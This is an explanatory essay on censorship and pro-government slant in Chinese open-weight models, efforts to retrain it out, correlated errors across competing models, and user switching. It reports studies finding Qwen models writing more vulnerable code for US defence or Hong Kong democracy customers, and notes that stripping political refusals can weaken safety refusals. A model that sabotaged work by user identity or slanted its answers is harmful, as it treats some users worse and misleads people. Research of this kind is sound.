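By 2026 several companies had turned to Alibaba's Qwen. In July the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released modified versions of Qwen 3.6 and of GLM 5.1, another Chinese model. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) describes finding and removing the weights responsible for the restrictions while leaving restrictions on harmful subjects in place.

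Interpretic AI released a modified version of Qwen3.8-27B on 31 October. The original censored 98 of 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set, and the modified version censored 4. The company calls its method a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code. It asked the political questions only in Chinese. It also cautions that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct, so its test could count an invented biography of Liu Xiaobo as an improvement on a refusal.

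Hirundo uses what it calls behavioural unlearning, extra training meant to remove one behaviour from a model while keeping its other abilities. On the company's own 500 questions, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0% in Qwen3-Coder, a coding model. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports a larger fall for Hirundo's version of Qwen3.6, from 89.8% to 2.8%.

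Interpretic and Hirundo both profit if customers believe that the originals are dangerous and the copies are safe. As of 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no outside replication of either result and no response from the Qwen team. The falls are too large for a somewhat lenient grader to account for all of them. The exact figures are less trustworthy, especially Interpretic's, because its grader is unnamed.

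*Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes another retrained copy of Qwen3.8-27B. Its developer, Nous Research, an American company that makes open-weight models, disclosed much more about its work, publishing the weights, the training data and the full test. The test has 803 prompts on subjects such as free expression, surveillance and democracy. For each prompt, Nous took two to four required facts from a dated source. A grading model, Grok 4.7, then marked whether the answer stated, missed or contradicted each fact, without being told which model had written the answer. Grok also had to quote any phrase in which the answer adopted the Chinese state's account as its own. Quoting the official line to identify it as the state's position didn't count.

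| Model | Facts (0 to 5) | Answers that adopt the official account |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inkling, the model that served as Arete's teacher | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.02 | 0.5% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, the original | 2.32 | 22% |

Nous removed every training prompt that overlapped the test, so Arete's improvement doesn't come simply from memorising the answers. GLM 5.3 stated slightly more of the facts than Arete but endorsed the official account far more often, so a model can give accurate information and still side with the government.

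### Slant that outlasts the repair

Ozerov's study, which the evaluation company Vals AI published in October 2026, covers a much wider range of models. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China and let them answer in their own words. Some questions were factual, and others asked for opinions or value judgments. The study scored each answer from −1 to +1 for "pro-China lean", which includes agreeing with official positions, describing the government favourably, and siding with state authority in general.

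Most of the recent Chinese models tested rarely refuse a question and often endorse the official position, though DeepSeek's latest still has a high refusal rate on political topics. Perplexity and Microsoft aimed mainly at questions that R1 blocked or evaded, and refusals are easy to recognise. Correcting an endorsement is a different task because someone has to decide what a fair answer would be, which is the same problem that makes simple neutrality rules fail.

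The slant also varied with the language and the system prompt. Most of the models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, though the differences were much larger in Chinese models. Answers were also slightly more favourable in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, than in the traditional script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Some models' answers shifted when the system prompt said they were working for a company in mainland China instead of one in the United States. Ozerov suspects that models infer from such clues whose perspective they should take.

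Running the Chinese models inside software for coding agents typically reduced both refusals and endorsements. Forcing them to answer only yes or no also changed the results, sometimes substantially, and made the models much more likely to reason about which reply the tester expected. A single before-and-after figure can therefore mislead. Interpretic's 4 out of 113 applies to questions in Chinese, and Nous drew its prompts from English-language sources. Someone asking in Russian through a company's customer service system may not see the same improvement.

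Some modified copies of Qwen leaned less and endorsed Chinese positions less often than the originals, but Ozerov found that the original slant could still "creep out". Hirundo has measured something similar in decision models, small models that judge what a larger AI system may answer, search for or do. Many companies build theirs on Qwen. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) used 496 pairs of requests, one about China and a comparable one about somewhere else. An unbiased model would rate both alike. A decision model from Perplexity, the company that had retrained R1 to remove its censorship, rated the requests about China 16 points higher on a 100-point scale of how much a request deserves restriction.

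Hirundo's patch cut that gap to 4.8 points. Across the models that started with a clear gap, the patch removed between 46% and 82% of it. One model, d3, still had a gap of 9.7 points, down from 23.1. For comparison, Google's own decision model scored 5.1 and OpenAI's about zero. Hirundo sells this repair and so had an incentive to report complete success, which makes its partial results more believable.

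Ozerov's scale measures how favourably a model describes the Chinese government from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, so a lower score means less agreement with Beijing but doesn't necessarily mean a more balanced answer. Retraining could push a model well past the middle, and its score would keep improving. The study also found official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China in the output of ordinary tasks, including work by OpenAI's most recent image model, so this slant can affect people who use non-Chinese products or don't ask about politics.

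### Weaker code for some customers

Several companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure software for customers whom Beijing might see as opponents. In May 2026 the American contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model. Its report, *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, found more vulnerable code when the prompt said the user was part of the US government, but no proof that anyone intended this.

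Hirundo then tested whether the effect was in the weights and whether retraining would remove it. It had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service more than 1,000 times, changing only the phrase that named the customer, and attacked each program with ready-made exploits. At least one attack succeeded on 70% of the programs for an American defence contractor and on 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral customer. Asking for secure code didn't close the gap between the American contractor and the neutral customer.

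In Hirundo's modified copy, none of these gaps was statistically significant. Luria concludes that removing the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party also removed the vulnerability. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because in another of the company's comparisons the modified copy still wrote significantly weaker code for the American contractor than for the neutral customer. Hirundo also chose the one task, out of 11, that showed the clearest gap in a small sample, so the effect in everyday programming is probably smaller. Nor do the comparisons isolate nationality, since a defence contractor differs in other ways from a football fan club, one of the neutral customers.

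The study can't show whether anybody put the gap there on purpose. A model might pick up the association from text in which certain names appear near hostile or careless writing. Intent matters less for repair than which behaviors people test. An outsider who checks only a model's answers about Tiananmen Square could publish a copy that passes every political test and still treats some users worse than others.

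### Refusals, framing and missing facts

Refusals are the easiest damage to repair, as Microsoft's 99.3% and Interpretic's 4 out of 113 both support. When the model already has the information, retraining only has to stop one recognisable behaviour, and the change carries over to subjects outside the training data. Compression can bring the refusals back, as R1 1776 showed, but users can at least see when this happens.

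Falsehoods and slanted framing are harder to remove than refusals. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, wrote 960 questions on 12 censored topics and kept 90 of those that Qwen3 answered least accurately. They favoured questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers over ones the model always refused, because they expected that a known way of suppressing refusals would remove most of the censorship on the refused questions.

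Casademunt and colleagues compared Qwen3's answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an American model and checked with another. Training Qwen3 to be honest about matters unrelated to China made it tell the truth about China more often, which it could hardly have done without knowing the facts. The censored Qwen3 could also judge whether its own answers were false almost as well as an uncensored model could. Yet none of the techniques the researchers tried eliminated all the false answers.

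Nous's results look better. Arete adopted the official account in 0.9% of answers, down from 22%, which closes about 97% of the gap with its teacher. Hirundo's decision models improved least, with 46% to 82% of their gap removed. The two tests measure different things, and it is easier to stop a model from writing official phrases than to change how suspiciously it rates a request that mentions China. On present evidence, outsiders can remove most of the slant they know how to test for, but some of the rest will remain.

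Missing knowledge is the hardest damage to repair and to measure. On Nous's test of facts, Arete closed only about 40% of the gap with its teacher. The rest of the gap shouldn't all be attributed to censorship, because Arete scored about the same as Muse Glimmer and better than Gemma, two American models of similar size, and may already know as much as a model that small can hold. Arete's gain may also not be new knowledge. An answer that contradicts any required fact scores zero, whatever else it gets right, so a model can improve its score a lot just by no longer denying facts.

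A model could have real gaps in its knowledge if its developer filtered the pretraining data. No test of R1 or Qwen isolates this effect. Whoever repaired the model would have to know which facts were missing and supply each one. That is feasible for a famous massacre, but much less so for thousands of small events, such as local strikes, that appear in few sources outside the country. Web search would help with these, as long as the web still has an honest account of them.

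So far, Chinese companies appear to have left a lot of sensitive material in their models and trained them not to use it, but that could change. BaiChuan has already told the regulator that it applies stricter standards to the text it collects from the web, and a government that saw foreigners routinely undoing its post-training would have a reason to demand more filtering. But filtering also removes knowledge that the model needs for other purposes, such as advising a company on the risks of investing in Taiwan.

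### The same tools in other hands

Anyone who can remove a slant from a model can also add one. Nous doesn't claim that Arete is neutral. It set out to "reinforce Western values", and its test covers the choice between state control and free markets, on which people in democracies disagree. Nous makes a reasonable case for pluralism, arguing that leading developers share a remarkably similar worldview and that open weights let others build models with different ones. But its test for propaganda checks only for the Chinese state's account, so a copy that repeated the US government's view of every dispute would get a perfect score.

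Open weights make capture easier as well as repair, because a government could use the same method on any open-weight model. Waight and colleagues needed only 6,400 state media documents to move Llama 2 towards the Chinese government's position, far fewer than the 40,000 questions that Perplexity collected to move R1 away from it. A ministry with modest funds could download a good foreign model, retrain it and offer it to schools as a national chatbot. Labels such as "uncensored" and "unbiased" don't help users tell a repaired model from a captured one, since the maker of any variant can choose them freely.

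The more serious drawback is that a repair could weaken protection against misuse. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, cybercrime and other serious harm, and people with access to the weights can weaken that training too. Casademunt and colleagues note that political refusals in Chinese models resemble their refusals of harmful requests, so a careless attempt to remove the political ones could also weaken the others.

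Repair doesn't have to have this effect. Microsoft tested three models on 320 harmful requests and found that MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than R1 or R1 1776, presumably because of the 110,000 safety examples. Leybovich reports that Hirundo's patched decision models still block harmful requests. These companies took care because they have reputations and customers to lose. Someone who wants to remove the protections has no such reason, and the original developer can't recall a copy that someone has already downloaded.

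Misuse also harms people who never chose the model. A user who dislikes a slanted variant can stop using it, but the victim of a cyberattack has no say in which model the attacker uses. The case for publishing weights is therefore strongest for models that answer questions well but would add little to what a criminal can already do, and it weakens as models become more capable. Developers who keep their strongest models closed for safety also prevent outsiders from repairing them, just as they would if they withheld the weights to protect a slant. For example, outsiders can retrain the Qwen models that Alibaba publishes, but they can only test the answers of the commercial Qwen-Max.

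## How independent are competing models of one another?

People who can't repair a slanted model can still compare it with others, but this helps only if the others don't share the slant. Competing companies train their models on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's answers, and they often start from the same downloaded weights. Ten models may therefore amount to far fewer than ten independent sources, just as ten newspapers that print the same agency report give only one account of an event.

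### Counting independent sources

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. Suppose *n* sources make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging all the sources then reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent ones would:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves the formula for repeated answers from one model, and the same steps work for different models. If each source's error has variance *σ*² and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the sum of *n* errors is the total of *n* variances of *σ*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average, *σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n*. The average of *m* independent sources has variance *σ*²/*m*, so the two variances are equal when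 *m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], which is the formula.

Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent sources. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of the chatbot market. Adding more models of the same kind would barely help, because the total can never exceed 1/*ρ*, here about 1.7. A tenth such model raises the total from 1.55 to 1.56, while a tenth source whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise it to 2.55, provided the user gave that source enough weight.

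The formula doesn't capture any bias that all the models share equally on every question, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their average. Averaging the answers can't remove such a bias either. The formula also assumes that users average what they read. Someone looking for an account of a massacre needs only one accurate answer and a reason to trust it, so the worst case is that every model leaves out the same thing.

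### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a hiring task. On one set of 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

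Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The models judged how two sentences were related, such as whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. A majority vote of the models was right 72.0% of the time, no better than the best single model. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The nine models amounted to 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes, while the same calculation for human annotators gave 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset.

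Two other studies found higher correlations. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known.

| Test | Models | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
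| Classifying software packages | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Spiro, forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The figure for forecasts is probably too high. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure without sharing any particular flaw. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from earlier research and may not be comparable.

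Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a broader version of this objection. Models can fail together because a question is hard, just as two students who have never met will both fail the hardest questions in an exam. When Jo and colleagues allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, so a question that every model got wrong because of a shared flaw would look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation almost vanished, although those models probably share training data. It returned as they added models from other companies. They concluded that they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method had hidden the similarity.

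Kohli's study partly avoids this problem by using disagreement among the human annotators to measure difficulty. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the real vote and an independent one on the main dataset, and not much more than a third on any dataset. For someone comparing chatbots, the cause also matters less than the result. If nine models leave out the same fact, comparing them won't reveal it, even if they left it out because the question was hard.

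Models also resemble one another on requests that have no single correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, scoring similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 is identical. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two answers to the same request will look alike on this scale. Even among answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Neither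 study compared the models with people given the same requests.

None of these tests covered disputed political questions. They are good evidence that models with different owners can still make the same errors, but they can't show whose interests those errors serve.

### One state's text in many companies' models

The strongest evidence that one government can influence the models of competing companies comes from six linked studies that Waight and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. They assembled two collections of Chinese state-coordinated media, one of 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and one of 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX for wording that overlapped extensively with these articles.

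The 1.64% of documents that matched outnumber CulturaX's documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate, while those mentioning political leaders and institutions matched about two to fifteen times as often. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect most of this text.

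Waight and colleagues tested memorisation with 1,000 phrases typical of these articles. Three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models each completed some of them nearly word for word. Text from the same government was therefore very probably in the training data of two competing companies that China doesn't regulate.

The pretraining experiment tested whether such text changes answers. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese, so it was a fairly clean starting point. The researchers trained separate copies on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar subjects, and on ordinary Chinese web text, then gave every copy the same post-training in English. All three made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After 64,000 documents, the copy trained on scripted news denied that China was an autocracy, while the copy trained on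 web text called it one. The comparison separates the effect of the state's wording from that of Chinese text in general.

Commercial models showed the pattern expected from this experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the question in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for other subjects. When a language model did the judging, larger models showed a bigger difference, with 88% for Claude Opus and 69% for the smaller Claude Sonnet.

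The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so each country's own media supply much of the text in that language. Two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models answered questions about each country in its own language and in English. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. The pattern held when the researchers compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

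Waight and colleagues write that none of the six studies is decisive alone. The comparison of countries shows only a correlation, and unfree countries differ from free ones in other ways. The Llama 2 experiment only approximates commercial training, and outsiders can't train a commercial model with and without state media to compare the two. The researchers also think the influence has so far been unintentional, because governments wrote this material for human readers. Together the studies make a convincing case that the influence exists, but its size in any commercial model is uncertain. Direct control still has a much larger effect. DeepSeek R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions, in both languages.

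In Besley and Prat's theory, the cost of paying each outlet separately helps protect the press from government capture. A state that fills the web with its own articles avoids this cost, because it pays for them once and every company that collects text from the web receives them. The effect is strongest for people who ask in that state's language. They may find a similar slant in each chatbot they try, while an English speaker using the same chatbots would see much less of it.

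### Copied answers and shared weights

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, creates a more direct link between competitors. The new model can pick up slants along with skills, as when DeepSeek R1's evasions passed to smaller models trained on its answers. Developers can also train on another model's outputs by accident, because the web now contains a lot of text that models wrote. Jiang and colleagues give such text as one possible reason why models from different companies sound alike.

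In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had been catching up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

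If the accusation is right, American and Chinese models are less independent than their ownership suggests. But the accused companies' models evade questions about Tiananmen Square that American models answer, so whatever the companies copied didn't override their own post-training. Distillation can also spread less slanted answers. Nous, for instance, made Qwen less favourable to Beijing by training it with the help of another model.

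Many products run on the same underlying model. A company can put its own name and system prompt on somebody else's weights, and any slant in those weights comes with them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the "component sharing hypothesis", which holds that systems built on the same foundation model or the same data tend to fail the same people. Kim and colleagues found some support for it. Models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy and other traits. Models in that dataset typically agreed about 40% of the time, so this modest increase suggests that much of the similarity has other causes.

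A government may build its model on a foreign one because pretraining costs so much. Singapore's national AI programme built a 2025 version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen. The programme's engineers can change how the model discusses Singapore, but they have much less reason to look for a slant about Taiwan or Hong Kong. It would be a mistake to count SEA-LION and Qwen as independent sources on those subjects without testing both.

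### Evidence that models differ

The best evidence for variety comes from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. The request was simply to "tell me about" the person, as an ordinary user might ask. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was on a five-point scale.

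American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was much more favourable to figures associated with equality and minority rights, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty. The Americans surveyed for *AI's Political Architecture* placed these two models the other way round. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's favoured central planning more than Alibaba's did. Each model rated its own text, so some of these differences may come from how each one uses the scale.

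Buyl and colleagues doubt that neutrality is a sensible aim. They argue that people define it from within a culture, so a law requiring it would invite political abuse. They would rather have regulators require transparency and prevent monopolies, and they see the variety among models as healthy. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the study, and Dolan (2026) reports the same main finding in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. The finding is a strong argument against assuming that all models answer alike, but a weaker one for relying on variety, because two models that rate different politicians favorably could still leave out the same event.

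In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) attribute the national slant to post-training. They tested seven open-weight models from China, France and the United States, each before and after post-training. Each version read accounts of disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and chose which side had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and asked the opposite question to filter out models that merely preferred the first name or a particular word.

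Six of the seven pretrained versions were close to neutral. Post-training moved the answers in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country in six of the seven families, though not the same six. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was the only Chinese model that ended strongly in China's favour, going from no measurable preference to odds of about 18 to 1. The other Chinese models ended near neutral or slightly against China.

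This may not contradict Waight and colleagues, even though Qwen's developers had pretrained it largely on Chinese text and it showed no pro-China slant until post-training. Bladon and Bent also found no clear evidence that post-training made models more sensitive to being asked in Chinese. But all their models were small, and they accept that a pretrained model may have a slant that doesn't show when it has to choose between two letters. The tests also measured different things, since a model can take China's side against Japan in a dispute over airspace without describing the Communist Party favourably. In the Llama 2 experiment every copy had the same post-training, so only the pretraining text could have caused the differences between them.

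Both findings can therefore be true. Pretraining text gives many models some of the same information and phrasing, and post-training then makes them differ according to who owns them. Having more providers helps most against slants that one company adds, but several companies can slant their models in the same direction. All three Western models in Bladon and Bent's test moved against China during post-training, so a user who compared only those three would have found agreement without learning whether it was justified.

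### A slant that the developer doesn't know about

A neutrality rule seems to do little against a slant that nobody at the company intended or noticed. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models neutral descriptions of historical events along with conflicting American, British, Soviet and Chinese views of them. The models favoured particular countries' versions, and simple instructions to avoid bias had only a limited effect.

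The rule is more useful as a reason to test. A developer can ask the same question in two languages and check that the answers agree. This is uniform neutrality with the language as the background data:

M(x | Turkmen) ≈ M(x | English)

A developer can run this test without knowing the correct answer or suspecting any particular government. If a model praises Turkmenistan's leaders more in Turkmen than in English, someone can investigate why. Waight and colleagues used the same comparison to find the slant, and a company could run it in every language it serves.

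Few companies have much reason to correct their models' answers in languages other than English. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that regulators, researchers and public benchmarks work almost entirely in English, so providers gain most from correcting their English answers. Users who speak only one language can't see what others receive, so they can't complain about the difference or switch because of it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models a political questionnaire in three languages. Four or five of the ten possible pairs of models swapped order in the political ranking between English and Spanish or French, although some of those models were already close together. A regulator who relied on an English test could recommend the wrong model to Spanish speakers. Ozerov's results on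 China also varied with the language of the question, which points to the same risk.

The choice of grader is another weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. This makes Anthropic's use of GPT-5 to check Claude's grading less reassuring, since two graders trained on the same web text could approve the same slant. Human graders who read the language and live outside the government's reach would be a better check, though slower and more expensive.

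A test that compares languages also misses any slant that is equally strong in both. And a company could pass it by, for example, translating every question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues warn that this would hide the state's influence on the model without removing it.

When a slant comes from shared training text, a neutrality rule backed by tests is still more promising than another provider trained on the same web. A developer that finds the slant can correct it in post-training, and the correction may carry over between related languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite an experiment in which political training in English alone shifted a model's answers almost equally in five Western European languages. Changing the pretraining text would go deeper, but the developer would need independent writing in the same language to replace the state's. A good deal of such writing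 exists for Chinese, in Taiwan and abroad, but there may be very little for Uyghur, where state media makes up a large share of the web text.

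## Do people leave a captured model when they can?

A developer who corrects a slant helps every user, including those who never suspected it. Competition mainly helps people who leave a slanted model or check its answers against another. To leave, a person has to notice the slant, care about it, have a better model available and then switch. Some people drop out at each step, so the share who leave is a product:

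share who leave = notice × care × have an alternative × switch

Each factor is a share of the people who got through the earlier steps. Suppose half of users notice a slant, half of those care, 80% of those have a better model available, and half of those switch. Then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10, so 10% of users leave and 90% stay. These shares are invented, but they show how a captured model could keep most of its users even in a competitive market.

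### Noticing a slant

Americans can often see a political slant in AI answers when asked to look for one. Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans judged the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). They compared anonymised answers head to head, making 180,126 evaluations in all (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). One Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and raters saw its answer as left-leaning.

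On 18 of the 30 questions, raters thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reports that raters saw no slant in Gemini 2.5's answers on 21 topics, a left slant on six and a right slant on three.

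DeepSeek's good result is weak evidence about state capture, because the questions were about American politics. An American who asked DeepSeek about abortion and taxes could reasonably conclude that it was one of the fairest models available, and then trust its answers about Taiwan.

xAI's result is surprising because Musk has campaigned against "woke" AI, and in a later run, in the summer of 2025, raters placed Grok furthest to the left. Other methods give a different ranking. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer 46 questions from a survey of American voters. Grok's models were the most conservative on average, although every model tested was still on the Democratic side. A model may pick a fairly conservative option in a questionnaire and still write paragraphs that readers find left-wing.

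People seem to choose Grok more for its reputation than for its answers. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. In a Stanford study from much the same period, people who didn't know which model they were reading rated xAI's answers among the most left-leaning. The bot on X may have answered differently from the models in that study, but Musk's ownership is a simpler explanation for Grok's appeal to Republicans.

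In ordinary use, people see one answer at a time and nobody asks them to look for bias. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI tool, which the researchers had biased towards one side, suggested how to continue their sentences. The participants' stated opinions moved towards that side, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor its effect. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that opinions shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text.

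### Agreement or balance?

In surveys by Hall and his colleagues, people of all parties preferred unslanted answers. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, users trusted the answers more and said they were more likely to consider using the model. If people behave as they say, a company that slants its model would lose customers from all parties.

Other evidence suggests that people prefer a model that agrees with them. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built two chatbots for checking news headlines. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect that outlook. In one experiment, 293 Americans saw examples of each bot's sources and chose which bot to use. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, and among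 conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one.

This experiment shows which slant people choose when they aren't offered a neutral bot, so it can't show whether they prefer agreement to balance. Many participants were probably choosing the news outlets they trusted more, since more than a third of conservatives and three quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning bot.

A better comparison comes from a large test of maximum equal approval, the standard under which people on each side of a dispute judge an answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 disputed issues without knowing which model had written them. The answers included three kinds that GPT-5.4 was instructed to write. The table gives their average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

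| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side | Average of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Gives a paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Each group liked its own side's answer best, but the balanced answer came close and did best overall. A company that wants customers from both sides has a reason to give balanced answers, while one that wants only conservatives or only liberals can gain a little by taking their side. On average, each side's approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced answer than for its own side's. But conservatives' approval was 26% lower on abortion, and liberals' was 14% lower on moving money from the police to social services. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying the other side was simply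 wrong.

These results still differ from the Stanford study, in which members of each party preferred unslanted answers even to those slanted their own way. This is probably because people often don't notice a slant they agree with. When Stray and colleagues asked whether an answer was fair, people rated one that argued only their own side at least as fair as a balanced one, with a difference of 2% or less. So some of the answers the Stanford raters called unslanted may have been ones they agreed with. This can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats also recognised a left-leaning slant in most companies' models.

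Neither study observed people switching models. Each participant in the 2026 test rated one answer per issue and never had to choose between two. A difference of 0.06 or 0.07 in approval is probably too small to make many people leave a chatbot they like for other reasons.

### What people do when they suspect bias

People who suspect a model of bias may keep using it and argue with it more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and some of these also saw a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians.

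People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but ChatGPT changed their beliefs only 28% less than it changed those of people who read no warning. The stronger warning also reduced their willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions by a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. The experiment offered no other chatbot, so it can't show how many would have switched. Most people who read no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, which suggests that few users had thought about it by early 2026.

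He and colleagues found even less resistance. Their bots labelled sources in blue or red, and most participants recognised which way each bot leaned. But when a bot wrongly called a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline still fell by about one point on a five-point scale, about as much as it rose when the bot correctly called a true headline true. The distance between a participant's politics and the bot's made little difference.

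Some people do boycott AI companies for political reasons. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers, which they link to campaign donations by AI companies and their executives. The movement objected to the donations, which the press reports, and not to ChatGPT's answers.

### Is there a better model to switch to?

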